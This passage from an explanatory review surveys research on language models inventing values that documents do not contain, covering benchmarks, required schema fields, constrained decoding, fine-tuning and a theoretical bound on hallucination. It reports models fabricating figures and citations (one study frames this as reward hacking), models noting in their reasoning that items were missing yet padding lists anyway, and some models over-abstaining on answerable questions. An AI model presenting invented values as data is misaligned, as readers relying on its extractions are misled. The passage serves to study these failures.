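A fair test would ask about the same fact in the same document with a value question, a presence question and a verification question. *ClinEdge* (2026) shows why pairing questions this way matters. It gave seven models six medical cases in both multiple-choice and free-response form, keeping the patient, image and clinical question the same. The pass/fail verdict differed between formats in 16 of the 42 pairs. The model passed only in free response in ten of these and only in multiple choice in six, so neither format was reliably easier. The totals alone, 12 passes in free response and 8 in multiple choice, would have hidden most of these changes. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) also changes only the answer format, but it uses questions that the input cannot answer, and a fair test would also need some that it can.

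Half of the items should be present in the document and half absent. For the present items, half of the verification questions should contain a true claim and half a false but plausible one. The model should also be allowed to reply that the document doesn't give the information, which for a presence question means answering "no". A model that always gave this reply would then score 50% on all three forms, so they would have the same baseline.

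Models may still use the option to abstain differently for each type of question. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano declined most open questions on thinly covered topics but did not decline as readily when verifying answers. Offering the option can also make models abandon correct answers. When Song and colleagues let models answer "unanswerable", Qwen2.5-7B switched to that answer on about 60% of the yes/no questions where it had correctly said "no" and had shown elsewhere that it knew the fact. GPT-4o did so on 7%.

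For this reason, the test should count fabrications, misextractions and omissions separately. Fabrications should include invented numbers, a "yes" to a presence question about an absent item, and any "yes" or "no" to a verification question about an absent item. The researchers also have to decide in advance how close a number must be to the correct value. *ExtractBench* requires counts to match exactly but has a setting that lets amounts differ by 0.1%. Under either rule, "12%" would be wrong for a rate of 12.4%, though a reader might accept it as rounding.

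### What chance cannot explain

Chance can explain much of the published gap in accuracy, perhaps all of it in C-FAITH and about half in the basketball questions. A guessed "no" is often right, while a guessed percentage almost never is. But chance does not explain why a model guesses. For the 60 reports without a dropout rate, any percentage was wrong and "not stated" would have been correct. All 60 fabrications happened because the model gave a percentage anyway, a habit that scoring rules in training may encourage by rewarding guesses.

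Correcting for chance also doesn't account for how much harm an error does. If a model wrongly says that a report gives no dropout rate, the table has a gap, and if it wrongly says that the report gives one, someone may waste time looking for it. But an invented "12%" looks like data, and it will be averaged with the 40 real rates unless someone checks it.

Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, measured how much wrong numbers can damage datasets that software compiles from scientific papers. In a controlled test with known errors, 89% of the twenty largest values in the uncleaned data were wrong. A search for the best material would pick those values first. The errors included wrong units and lost decimal points, and Manoj and colleagues had no confirmed hallucinations in their own database of crystal measurements. But they describe an invented value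 as plausible, within the normal range and unsupported by the source. An invented dropout rate of 12% would fit that description, and a check for extreme values would miss it.

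## What do models do when the number is not in the document?

When a document doesn't contain the requested number, some models nearly always say so, while others invent an answer about half the time or more. A model's reading ability only partly predicts how often it invents an answer. Models abstain more often when something points to the gap, such as a visible blank in the text or a prompt that mentions the answer may be missing.

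### Fabrication rates on made-up records

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) introduced RIKER, a method that generates documents from a database of facts. Software fills the database with invented people, properties and companies, then uses fixed templates, without a language model, to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database serves as the answer key, so nobody has to read the documents to find out what they leave out.

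Some questions about absent items name a person or company that appears in none of the documents. These names come from the same pool as the real ones, so they sound just as plausible. Other questions ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The right answer to both kinds is "Unknown" or "N/A".

In the larger study described earlier, Roig put such questions to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses the next token. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate, in percent, that each of seven models reached at any temperature.

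| Model | 32,000 tokens of documents | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35 | 7.36 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84 | 22.08 | 33.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

At the shortest length, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of the questions about absent items, and the median model to about 25%. Seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens none did, but Roig tested only 11 models at that length, leaving out GLM 4.5 and others that don't natively support such long inputs.

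Real users would probably see higher rates, since they rarely know which temperature suits a model best. A higher temperature led to fewer fabrications in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, so the common advice to set the temperature to zero for factual work is not a reliable fix.

The rates also depend heavily on which questions are asked. Roig's first study had only about 11 questions on absent items at the shortest length, and Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to them 40.9% of the time. In the larger study, its rate at that length was 7%. A company that tests a model on a dozen missing values could easily misjudge it.

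Roig does not break the results down by answer type, so we can't tell whether a missing deposit leads to more fabrications than a missing name. The comparison should be possible, because the scoring software already handles numbers and names differently and Roig plans to release the raw answers. It would have to account for differences in instructions, though, because some RIKER questions include an instruction to reply with only the number, and a model asked for a missing deposit in this way can't abstain without breaking that instruction.

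### Reading well and declining to invent

Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 89.95% of the questions about facts in a single document, a score that Roig calls "grounding". In the same runs, it fabricated answers to 53.04% of the questions about absent items. Grounding scores alone would not have shown how much more Llama fabricated than GLM 4.5 Air. With each model at its best temperature, Llama scored 90.18% on grounding and GLM 91.47%, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.50% of the questions about absent items and GLM to 3.37%.

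Models with higher grounding scores tend to fabricate less. Across the 35 models, the published grounding and fabrication scores have a correlation of about −0.7. Roig concludes that grounding and resistance to fabrication are distinct and weakly correlated, but a correlation of this size isn't weak. The two are still distinct, since models with similar grounding scores can fabricate at very different rates. Among the 17 models with grounding of at least 89%, fabrication ranged from 2% to 53%.

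Model size doesn't reliably predict fabrication either. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more often than both the 8B and 405B versions. Roig suspects that the developers of the GLM and MiniMax models trained them specifically not to fabricate, which would explain why whole families do well. Roig has no direct evidence of this.

Such training plausibly works. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a reasoning model on a single problem about a payphone, with the sentence giving the initial rate removed. The model then abstained more often on other unanswerable questions. The gain disappeared when the model was trained on the same problem with the sentence restored. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the model must have learned from the missing information rather than from the topic or the extra practice.

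### What the question takes for granted

A value question such as "What was the dropout rate?" presupposes that the report gives the answer, which a presence question does not. If models tend to accept what a question presupposes, they should fabricate answers to value questions more often than to presence questions.

Presupposition could explain why asking for a value is riskier than asking whether the document contains it, but not why numbers would be riskier than names, since "Who led the trial?" also presupposes an answer. If presupposition does raise the risk, verification questions would offer limited protection, because "Did more than 20 patients drop out?" still presupposes that the report contains the answer.

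Some evidence suggests that models go along with presuppositions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), researchers gave five small models 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false premise. The models answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the others.

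Asking the models whether a question's premise was sound helped only a little. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 at telling sound questions from flawed ones. The fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.43 because it approved nearly every question. So a question that presupposes nothing is useful only if the model can recognise that the information is missing. That should be easier when the model has a document to check than when it must rely on general knowledge, as the Reddit questions required.

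*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested how eight systems handle false premises in questions about legal texts. The systems used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a model. The questions covered the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code. One question asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and based an answer on it.

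The table compares false-premise questions with general research questions. Each rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, averaged here over the systems.

| Question set | Number of false-premise questions | Rate on general questions | Rate on false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, GDPR | 8 | 29% | 20% |
| Benchmark, civil code | 5 | 23% | 45% |
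| Written by a legal expert, GDPR | 26 | 19% | 29% |
| Written by a legal expert, civil code | about 31 | 19% | 31% |

The benchmark's 13 false-premise questions are too few to support any conclusion, and the results for the two laws conflict. The expert's questions, on which Das and colleagues tested six of the systems, are better evidence. (The figure of 31 is inferred from their percentages.) On average, the systems hallucinated 10 to 12 percentage points more often when the premise was false. One system that used GPT-5 made no errors on the 13 benchmark questions but hallucinated on almost a third of the expert's.

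This fits the idea that presupposition encourages fabrication, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the false-premise questions concerned different points of law from the general ones. An answer could also reject the premise correctly and still count as hallucinated because of some other claim in it.

### When the gap is visible

Models do not always invent a value when a question presupposes one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) took synthetic documents on finance, law, medicine, news and technology and replaced the answer to one question in each with "[REDACTED]". They then asked 14 models that question. For 259 of the documents, they also asked it with the answer restored.

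This gave 3,624 usable pairs of responses. The models held back in 96.6% of cases when the answer was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was there, so they were not just refusing to answer. Şenol and colleagues counted a hedged guess as holding back, which is lenient for extraction, where the hedge tends to get lost. But in a sample that people also coded, the software that classified the responses often missed cautious answers, so the true rate of holding back may be higher.

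These results are among the most recent on absent items. Şenol and colleagues ran the test in August 2026 on models including Claude 5 Sonnet, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4, all without step-by-step reasoning. There seem to be no comparable figures for the strongest models available in December 2026. A model that does well on free-form questions may also still do badly on forms. Usman found that GPT-5.5 always invented an answer when a required field left it no alternative.

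The models failed to abstain in only 3.4% of cases, compared with a median fabrication rate of about 25% in Roig's study. Newer models may account for some of this difference, but the "REDACTED" marker probably explains much of it, because it shows where a value is missing. An ordinary trial report that omits the dropout rate has no such marker, so the model has to work out that nothing in the text answers the question. RIKER's leases without a pet clause are closer to this case, so its rates are probably a better guide to real documents.

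Şenol and colleagues also asked about people, places and organisations that don't exist, without supplying a document. Models' results on these questions poorly predicted their results on the redacted documents. On a combined score for restraint and well-judged confidence, Nova Pro ranked tenth of 14 models on the nonexistent entities but first on the redacted documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the nonexistent entities and eleventh on the documents. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a relationship, but someone choosing a model for extraction should test it on documents with missing values rather than on questions about nonexistent entities.

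### Does the model detect the gap?

A model might fabricate an answer because it fails to detect internally that information is missing, or it might detect this and answer anyway. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to distinguish these cases using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by removing essential information or adding a contradiction.

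While seven models worked on the problems, the researchers recorded their hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. They then trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on these numbers. The first predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the second predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in its written answer. On the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance, the first probe scored between 0.66 and 0.87 depending on the model, and the second between 0.83 and 0.94.

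One problem asked for the number of licence plates whose two letters are different but also the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. From its hidden states, the first probe correctly classified the problem as unsolvable, and the second correctly predicted that the model would answer as if it were solvable. This was typical of unsolvable problems, where the hidden states behind fabricated answers differed from those behind abstentions mainly on the second probe. The hidden states often contained some signal that the problem was flawed, even when the models gave a number.

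Xiros and colleagues also compared four prompts. The first only asked for a solution. The second allowed the answer "unsolvable", the third added that the problem was very likely unsolvable, and the fourth said the cause would be a contradiction or missing information. Models abstained more on unsolvable problems as the hints became stronger. They rarely gave up on solvable problems under the first three prompts, but the researchers didn't test the fourth on solvable problems.

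The hints mostly changed what the models said. With the third prompt, the second probe's prediction alone changed for 55.2% of Gemma 4 31B's responses to unsolvable problems, and the first probe's alone changed for 8.4%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B with the second prompt, where the figures were nearly equal, at 18.9% and 17.6%.

However, a probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. Xiros and colleagues tested this by pushing the hidden states in the directions the probes had identified. The two Qwen models they tested abstained more often, but Llama and Gemma behaved as before. The first probe may also have partly detected signs of editing, since all the unsolvable problems were altered versions of solvable ones. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that models detect that a figure is missing and make one up anyway.

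Xiros and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond mathematics, but they describe similar results for questions about documents. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues found that probes could separate answerable from unanswerable questions about a supplied text. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable improved the models' F1 score for abstention by up to 80 points. Those models were much older, but the two studies together make it likely that such a hint also reduces fabrication in document extraction.

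The hint could do more harm there than in mathematics. Song and colleagues found that offering the answer "unanswerable" made Qwen2.5-7B abandon many correct answers to yes/no questions. Omissions are already the most common error in some extraction studies, and telling the model that a value is very likely missing could add to them. Mathematics problems are also only a few lines long. The signal that something is missing may be much weaker in a long report, which could be one reason fabrication rises with document length.

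### Training that teaches a model to expect numbers

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised examples, can also make it more likely to add numbers that are not in the document. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) studied this in Mistral-7B, a small model. They fine-tuned one version on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. They then had the original model and both fine-tuned versions summarise 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts, only words and sometimes percentages.

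The original model's summaries appeared to contain unsupported sums of money in 5.4% of cases, but most of these were amounts it had copied correctly. The rate was 82.5% after training on financial writing and 90.8% after the additional training (the 90.8% comes from the results tables; the abstract gives 98%). On the texts without amounts, the original model's rate was 0.8%, while the fine-tuned versions invented sums in 96.7% and 90.0% of their summaries.

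Li and Liu conclude that training on numerical tasks makes fabrication worse. This holds for texts that contained amounts, where the rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7%. On texts without amounts, the closest equivalent to an absent item, training on financial writing increased fabrication, and the additional numerical training slightly reduced it. Lack of skill with numbers doesn't seem to be the cause either. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of answers right to within 1%, compared with none for the original model, but the version trained on both calculations and financial writing still invented amounts in nine out of ten summaries.

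The invented amounts were often the same. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the version with additional training on financial writing, whatever the text was about. When one text said that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no amounts, the original model repeated the 142%, while the version with additional training reported revenue of 1.3 billion dollars and growth of 13%. It had apparently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and it filled in all three from memory.

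Nobody had asked these models for a figure, so presupposition can't explain the result. The effect may be unusually large because Li and Liu used one small model and synthetic training examples with very uniform wording. But a smaller effect could appear whenever a company fine-tunes a model on documents that always contain the requested numbers. Li and Liu didn't design any of their training data to teach the model when to leave a number out, so an obvious remedy to test is adding examples where the figure is missing and the correct output omits it.

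## Do required fields make models invent numbers?

Required fields can make a model invent values that it would otherwise report as missing, although the main experiments on this did not use numbers. The cause is the required format of the answer rather than the wording of the question. A model asked "How many patients dropped out?" can reply "the report gives no figure". But extraction software often gives the model a schema, a fixed list of fields and the type of value each may hold, and the model cannot give that reply in a field that accepts only whole numbers.

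### Fields without a correct value

The invented trial report from earlier doesn't mention dropouts. The table shows four fields a schema might contain. "Null" marks an empty value in JSON, the text format most of this software uses.

| Field | Values the schema accepts | Correct value for the trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dropouts | Whole number | None exists |
| Number of dropouts, nullable | Whole number or null | null |
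| Does the report state the number of dropouts? | true or false | false |
| Did more than 20 patients drop out? | true or false | None exists |

A yes/no field always has a correct value for a presence question, but for a verification question it has the same problem as the plain number field, since "true" and "false" both make a claim about dropouts. The problem comes from having no value for "not reported", so adding one to a number field can fix it. Developers sometimes use a code such as −1 for this, but a program that isn't written to handle the code will average it with the real figures.

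In a JSON schema, a required field must appear in the output, but the field's type determines whether its value can be null. When OpenAI launched its strict output mode in 2024, developers had to mark every field as required, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. They could still imitate an optional field by adding null to its permitted types, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*. Google's fields are optional by default. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and a model without enough context answers mainly from its training data. If the document doesn't report a dropout figure, a value produced this way would be fabricated.

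Some test designs require models to invent values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on extracting data from images, requires models to fill a missing required field with its default value if it has one. If it has no default but has a fixed list of answers, models must use the first answer on the list. If the list for "Was the trial blinded?" were "yes, no", a model following this rule would record a trial as blinded when the report didn't mention blinding.

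Software can show the schema to the model and hope for the best, or it can enforce the schema through constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, the software works out the set A of tokens that could continue a valid output. It blocks all the others and rescales the probabilities of those that remain:

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A), for each token t in A.

Suppose that after the field name "dropouts" the model gives "null" a probability of 90%, "1" a probability of 4%, "2" 3%, and the other digits 3% between them. If the schema accepts only whole numbers, the software blocks "null", and the other probabilities rise to 40%, 30% and 30%. A model that would have abstained nine times in ten now gives a number every time, and readers can't tell from the output that it would probably have abstained.

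Constrained decoding is useful when an answer exists. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six small models answering a letter puzzle in JSON scored 1 to 3 points higher on average with constraints than without. But correctly formatted output can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17–31% of the values wrong.

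### From 2% to 100%

The best-known evidence that forms cause fabrication is *PhantomFill*, from July 2026. Usman asked 13 models how people had reacted to 40 social media posts. The input gave the number of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, so any description of the reaction was a fabrication. Each model answered in three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON in which every field accepted either null or "insufficient_evidence"
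- JSON with required fields that accepted neither

The forms asked for the overall sentiment and the level of controversy, both chosen from fixed lists, plus a list of main themes and a representative reaction. None of these fields was numeric. The table gives the percentage of answers with fabrications.

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to abstain | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
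| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Average of nine open-weight models, including Gemma 4 e4B | 91 | 94 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 fabricated in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in required fields that did not accept null. This is the widely quoted rise from 2% to 100%. GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing when the form let it abstain, so JSON itself was not the problem.

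No other model showed a jump like this. The nine open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of their prose answers on average, so required fields could add at most 9 points. Haiku fabricated nothing on the required form because it refused to fill it in and wrote an explanation instead. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. An extraction program would treat these refusals as formatting errors, and constrained decoding would have prevented them. The prose figures are less certain than the form figures because another model judged the prose, while a program checked the forms.

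A second test used 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again went from inventing details in 0% of cases when answering in prose to 100% with required fields. It made up the customer's mood in all 20 tickets, choosing "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, but it made up complaints in only 3 and a quote in none, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. These results contradict Usman's abstract, which describes the model as quoting customers it never heard. When the transcript was available, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

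Like the mood field, a whole-number field has no room for a disclaimer, so a model that behaves like GPT-5.5 would probably make up a dropout figure too. But the ticket gave some reason to guess that the customer was frustrated, whereas nothing in the trial report suggests 18 dropouts, so a model may be less likely to guess a count than a mood. Only a test with numeric fields could settle this.

Instructions did little to stop models from making up answers for required fields. When models answered in prose, telling them not to infer sentiment cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though Usman ran only ten trials per model. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) also found that some models follow instructions in the schema over those in the prompt,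 while others make too little use of the schema's descriptions. A prompt instruction such as "leave the field blank if the report gives no figure" is therefore unreliable if the schema doesn't accept a blank.

### Lists with a minimum length

PhantomFill used synthetic inputs, and in its main comparison the software did not enforce the schema. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) used 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and medical case reports, and tested schemas with and without enforcement. Eight open-weight models had to list certain items in each document, such as the requests in an email. In 105 of the documents there was nothing to list. The table shows how often the models listed something anyway.

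| Schema | Lists with at least one false entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one entry, shown to the model | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one entry, enforced | 82.4% |
| Minimum of one entry, enforced, with "N/A" permitted | 30.0% |

Showing the models a minimum added only 7 points, while enforcing it added 48, so most of the harm came from the software blocking the empty list. Even then the rate stayed below 100%, because the entries were text and a model could still write something like "none found". A whole-number field doesn't allow that, so enforcing one without allowing null would produce a fabrication every time.

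The false entries were often real text from the document. Given a stated minimum of three requests and an email containing only one, Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, the sentence after it, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Across documents with fewer items than an enforced minimum of three or five, about 80% of the surplus entries were text from the document that wasn't the kind requested. A model required to enter the number of dropouts might similarly give 120 or 12, which both appear in the trial report. Checking that the number occurs in the document would not catch this fabrication.

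Software that checks outputs against the schema can make this worse. Many libraries send an invalid reply back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel sent back each list shorter than the stated minimum once. Before the retry, 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's short lists had more entries than the document supported, and afterwards 69% did. Kimi K3's share rose from 14% to 78%. The software would also reject a correct null in a whole-number field and prompt the model again.

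Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of overlong lists from 43–47% to 81–83% when the schema showed a minimum. For almost nine in ten of those lists, the model wrote in its reasoning that the document had too few items. At least here, failure to notice the gap can't fully explain the false entries.

### Does a way to abstain solve the problem?

Arguably, the schema is at fault for all this, and developers only need to make the field nullable. Google Cloud's *Controlled generation JSON output with null values* recommends this when the model lacks context. In PhantomFill, it worked perfectly for GPT-5.5 and mostly worked for Opus.

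The option to abstain did much less for PhantomFill's open-weight models. Usman also tested five of them with constrained decoding and a schema that permitted null or "insufficient_evidence", and they fabricated in all 200 trials. They chose "insufficient_evidence" 12 times, but only for the level of controversy, after describing a reaction that nobody had written. Usman concludes that the models notice the option but don't use it when that would mean giving no answer. But these five models had fabricated in 82–100% of their prose answers, so they may simply have been poor at recognising missing evidence.

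Barali and Paudel's open-weight models did better. On the empty documents, allowing "N/A" reduced false entries to slightly below the rate without a minimum. With enforced minimums of three and five, allowing "N/A" cut the share of overlong lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The share without a minimum was 34.5%, so this undid about 70% of the increase. A dropout field is more like the first case, since it needs only one value. A lack of alternatives can't explain the 30.0% that remained.

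Where the option to abstain appears also matters. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions about long passages and removed the correct answers to two of every five questions. In the first format, the model matched five questions to a shared list of answers, and the instructions allowed it to write "none". In the second, each question had its own three options, and the instructions still allowed "none". In the third, "None of these answers is correct" was one of the options. A false answer is an answer to a question whose correct option was missing, and a false abstention is an abstention on a question whose correct option was present.

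| Model | False answers: shared list, "none" in instructions | False answers: own options, "none" in instructions | False answers: own options, "none" printed | False abstentions: shared list | False abstentions: "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 17% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 58% | 55% | 2% | 9% |
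| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 46% | 0% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 57% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Average of all 11 | 76% | 57% | 38% | 6% | 17% |

Compared with the shared list, the printed option lowered false answers in every model and raised false abstentions in ten of the 11. But those formats also differ in whether each question has its own options. In a fairer comparison, between the two formats where each question did, the printed option lowered false answers from 57% to 38% on average. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model that picks at random from four printed options will choose "none" a quarter of the time. On a second set of shorter passages, printing the option made almost no difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash (10.0% to 9.5%) or Qwen3-32B (49.5% to 50.0%).

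Permission to admit uncertainty can have a large effect in free text too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then asked 12 open-weight models 900 questions about court cases and about scientific and medical literature. A third of the questions had no correct citation. On these, 55.02% of replies to the plain question contained a fabricated citation. The rate fell to 13.93% when the prompt also told the model to admit uncertainty rather than guess.

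Much of this fall came from models citing less often. Across all questions, the share of replies with any citation dropped from 67.7% to 31.9%, so the models probably left out some correct citations too. The effect varied widely between models. A hand check also found that about a fifth of the citations Naboulsi's AI judge called fabricated were real. The models had no document to read and were supplying references rather than figures.

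Naboulsi also tested the opposite demand by asking for at least two citations, a requirement similar to a minimum list length. This raised fabrication from 16.15% to 44.92% on questions about well-known works, for which real citations existed. Requiring more values than a model can supply may therefore cause errors even when some of the information is available.

Allowing a field to be null can lead models to omit values. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) describes recent models returning null for whole groups of numbers. On a report about a building's ventilation, the model Luna left all 72 values for individual floors blank because it couldn't work out the totals from a diagram. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens. The business-document benchmark *ExtractBench* penalizes a null in place of a real value as much as a wrong value, though the wrong value is often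 worse for a user.

Suppose the averages from Eltahir and colleagues applied to the 100 trial reports discussed earlier, 60 of which don't state a dropout rate. Moving from the shared list to the printed "none" would reduce fabrications from about 46 to 23 and increase omissions from about 2 to 7. That looks like a good trade for most purposes, but the averages come from multiple-choice questions and could be quite different for a number field that allows null.

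### How much of the numeric disadvantage is due to the format?

If the form enforces a whole-number field, any model would invent a dropout rate for all 60 reports that lack one, whereas a good model could fill in a presence field correctly for all 60. This gap is entirely due to the format, and an enforced verification field that doesn't allow null would do just as badly as the number field.

Once both fields have a value for "not reported", the rest of the gap depends on the model. If the models treated numbers as they treated sentiment, the format would account for practically all of GPT-5.5's fabrications, but for about 6 percentage points among PhantomFill's open-weight models, which fabricated 94% of the time even when they could abstain.

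The little evidence on actual numbers also shows that letting a model abstain doesn't always stop it from inventing them. In Gougherty and Clipp's study, the old Google model filled in most of the missing infection percentages even though it could write "NA". Many of Roig's models also fabricated answers when they could have replied "Unknown", though not all of those questions were numeric.

The format is therefore probably the main cause of invented numbers when a capable model fills in number fields that don't accept null. It is a minor cause for models that rarely abstain anyway. It can't explain the gap in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, where models answered in free text and still made more errors on quantities than on yes/no questions.

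## Why is producing a number harder than judging a statement?

To give the right number, a model has to prefer it to every plausible wrong one, whereas to judge a statement it only has to decide whether the one number in it is right. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang turned this intuition into a theorem in the September 2025 paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They also attribute hallucination partly to the way benchmarks score models. Neither argument is specific to numbers or documents, so it isn't obvious how far each one applies here.

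### Using a model's probabilities as a classifier

The theorem is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to answer questions well. It starts from a set of plausible outputs, such as every sentence that gives a certain person a birthday. Some of these outputs are valid and form the set V. The others are errors and form the set E. The base model gives each output x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate is the total probability of all the errors:

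err = p̂(E).

Kalai and colleagues then define a test called "Is-It-Valid", in which the task is to label individual outputs as valid or as errors. Half of the test items come from p, the distribution of the training texts. The researchers assume that p contains no errors, so these items are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E.

Nobody asks the model to take this test. Instead, a simple rule uses the probabilities the model already has. It labels x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The share of test items that the rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is

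err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between p̂(A) and p(A), the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the set A of outputs above the threshold. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Base models should have a small δ, because otherwise they could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities of these outputs up or down, and training would already have made that improvement.

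The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. An error that the rule labels as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The rule can also label valid outputs as errors. If these make up a share m of the training distribution, they add m/2 to err_iiv. A calibrated model also gives the outputs below the threshold a total probability of about m. At most |V|/|E| of that can be on valid outputs, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be on errors.

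### 364 wrong birthdays

Suppose the question is when a certain person was born, as a day and month, and the training data contain no trace of the answer. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. "I don't know" is also valid, so |V|/|E| is 2/364. If texts about birthdays always give a date, a calibrated model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date as an error. It is right about all the wrong dates and wrong about all the correct ones, which makes err_iiv 0.5. Since no output is above the threshold, δ is 0, and

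err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%, so the bound is very close.

Adding honest abstentions to the training data would only partly solve this. If 40% of the texts about such people list the birthday as unknown, a calibrated model will abstain 40% of the time and make up a date almost 60% of the time. The bound is then about 59.5%. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would abstain far more often than its training texts do. Its δ would be 0.6, which makes the bound negative.

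Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is, roughly, at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

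### Why the bound fails for true/false questions

A true/false question has only one wrong answer, so |E| is 1 and the threshold 1/|E| is also 1. No probability can be greater than 1, so the rule labels every answer as an error and is wrong on exactly half of the test, however much the model knows. With one valid answer, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0, which adds no information because an error rate can't be negative.

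The formula's lower bound on the error rate is 99.5% for an unknown birthday and 0% for an unknown true/false fact, but a model that knows nothing still gets half of the true/false questions wrong. The formula is informative only when wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones.

Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for questions with exactly one correct answer among C choices and no option to abstain:

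err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt.

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type could reach on the Is-It-Valid test, with any threshold. The paper's example is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". Its opt for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" is therefore 0.5, and it must be wrong at least half the time.

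The table shows the formula's results for a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all (opt = 50%) and for one that usually can (opt = 10%).

| Possible answers | 2 × (1 − 1/C) | Minimum error rate, opt = 50% | Minimum error rate, opt = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 10% |
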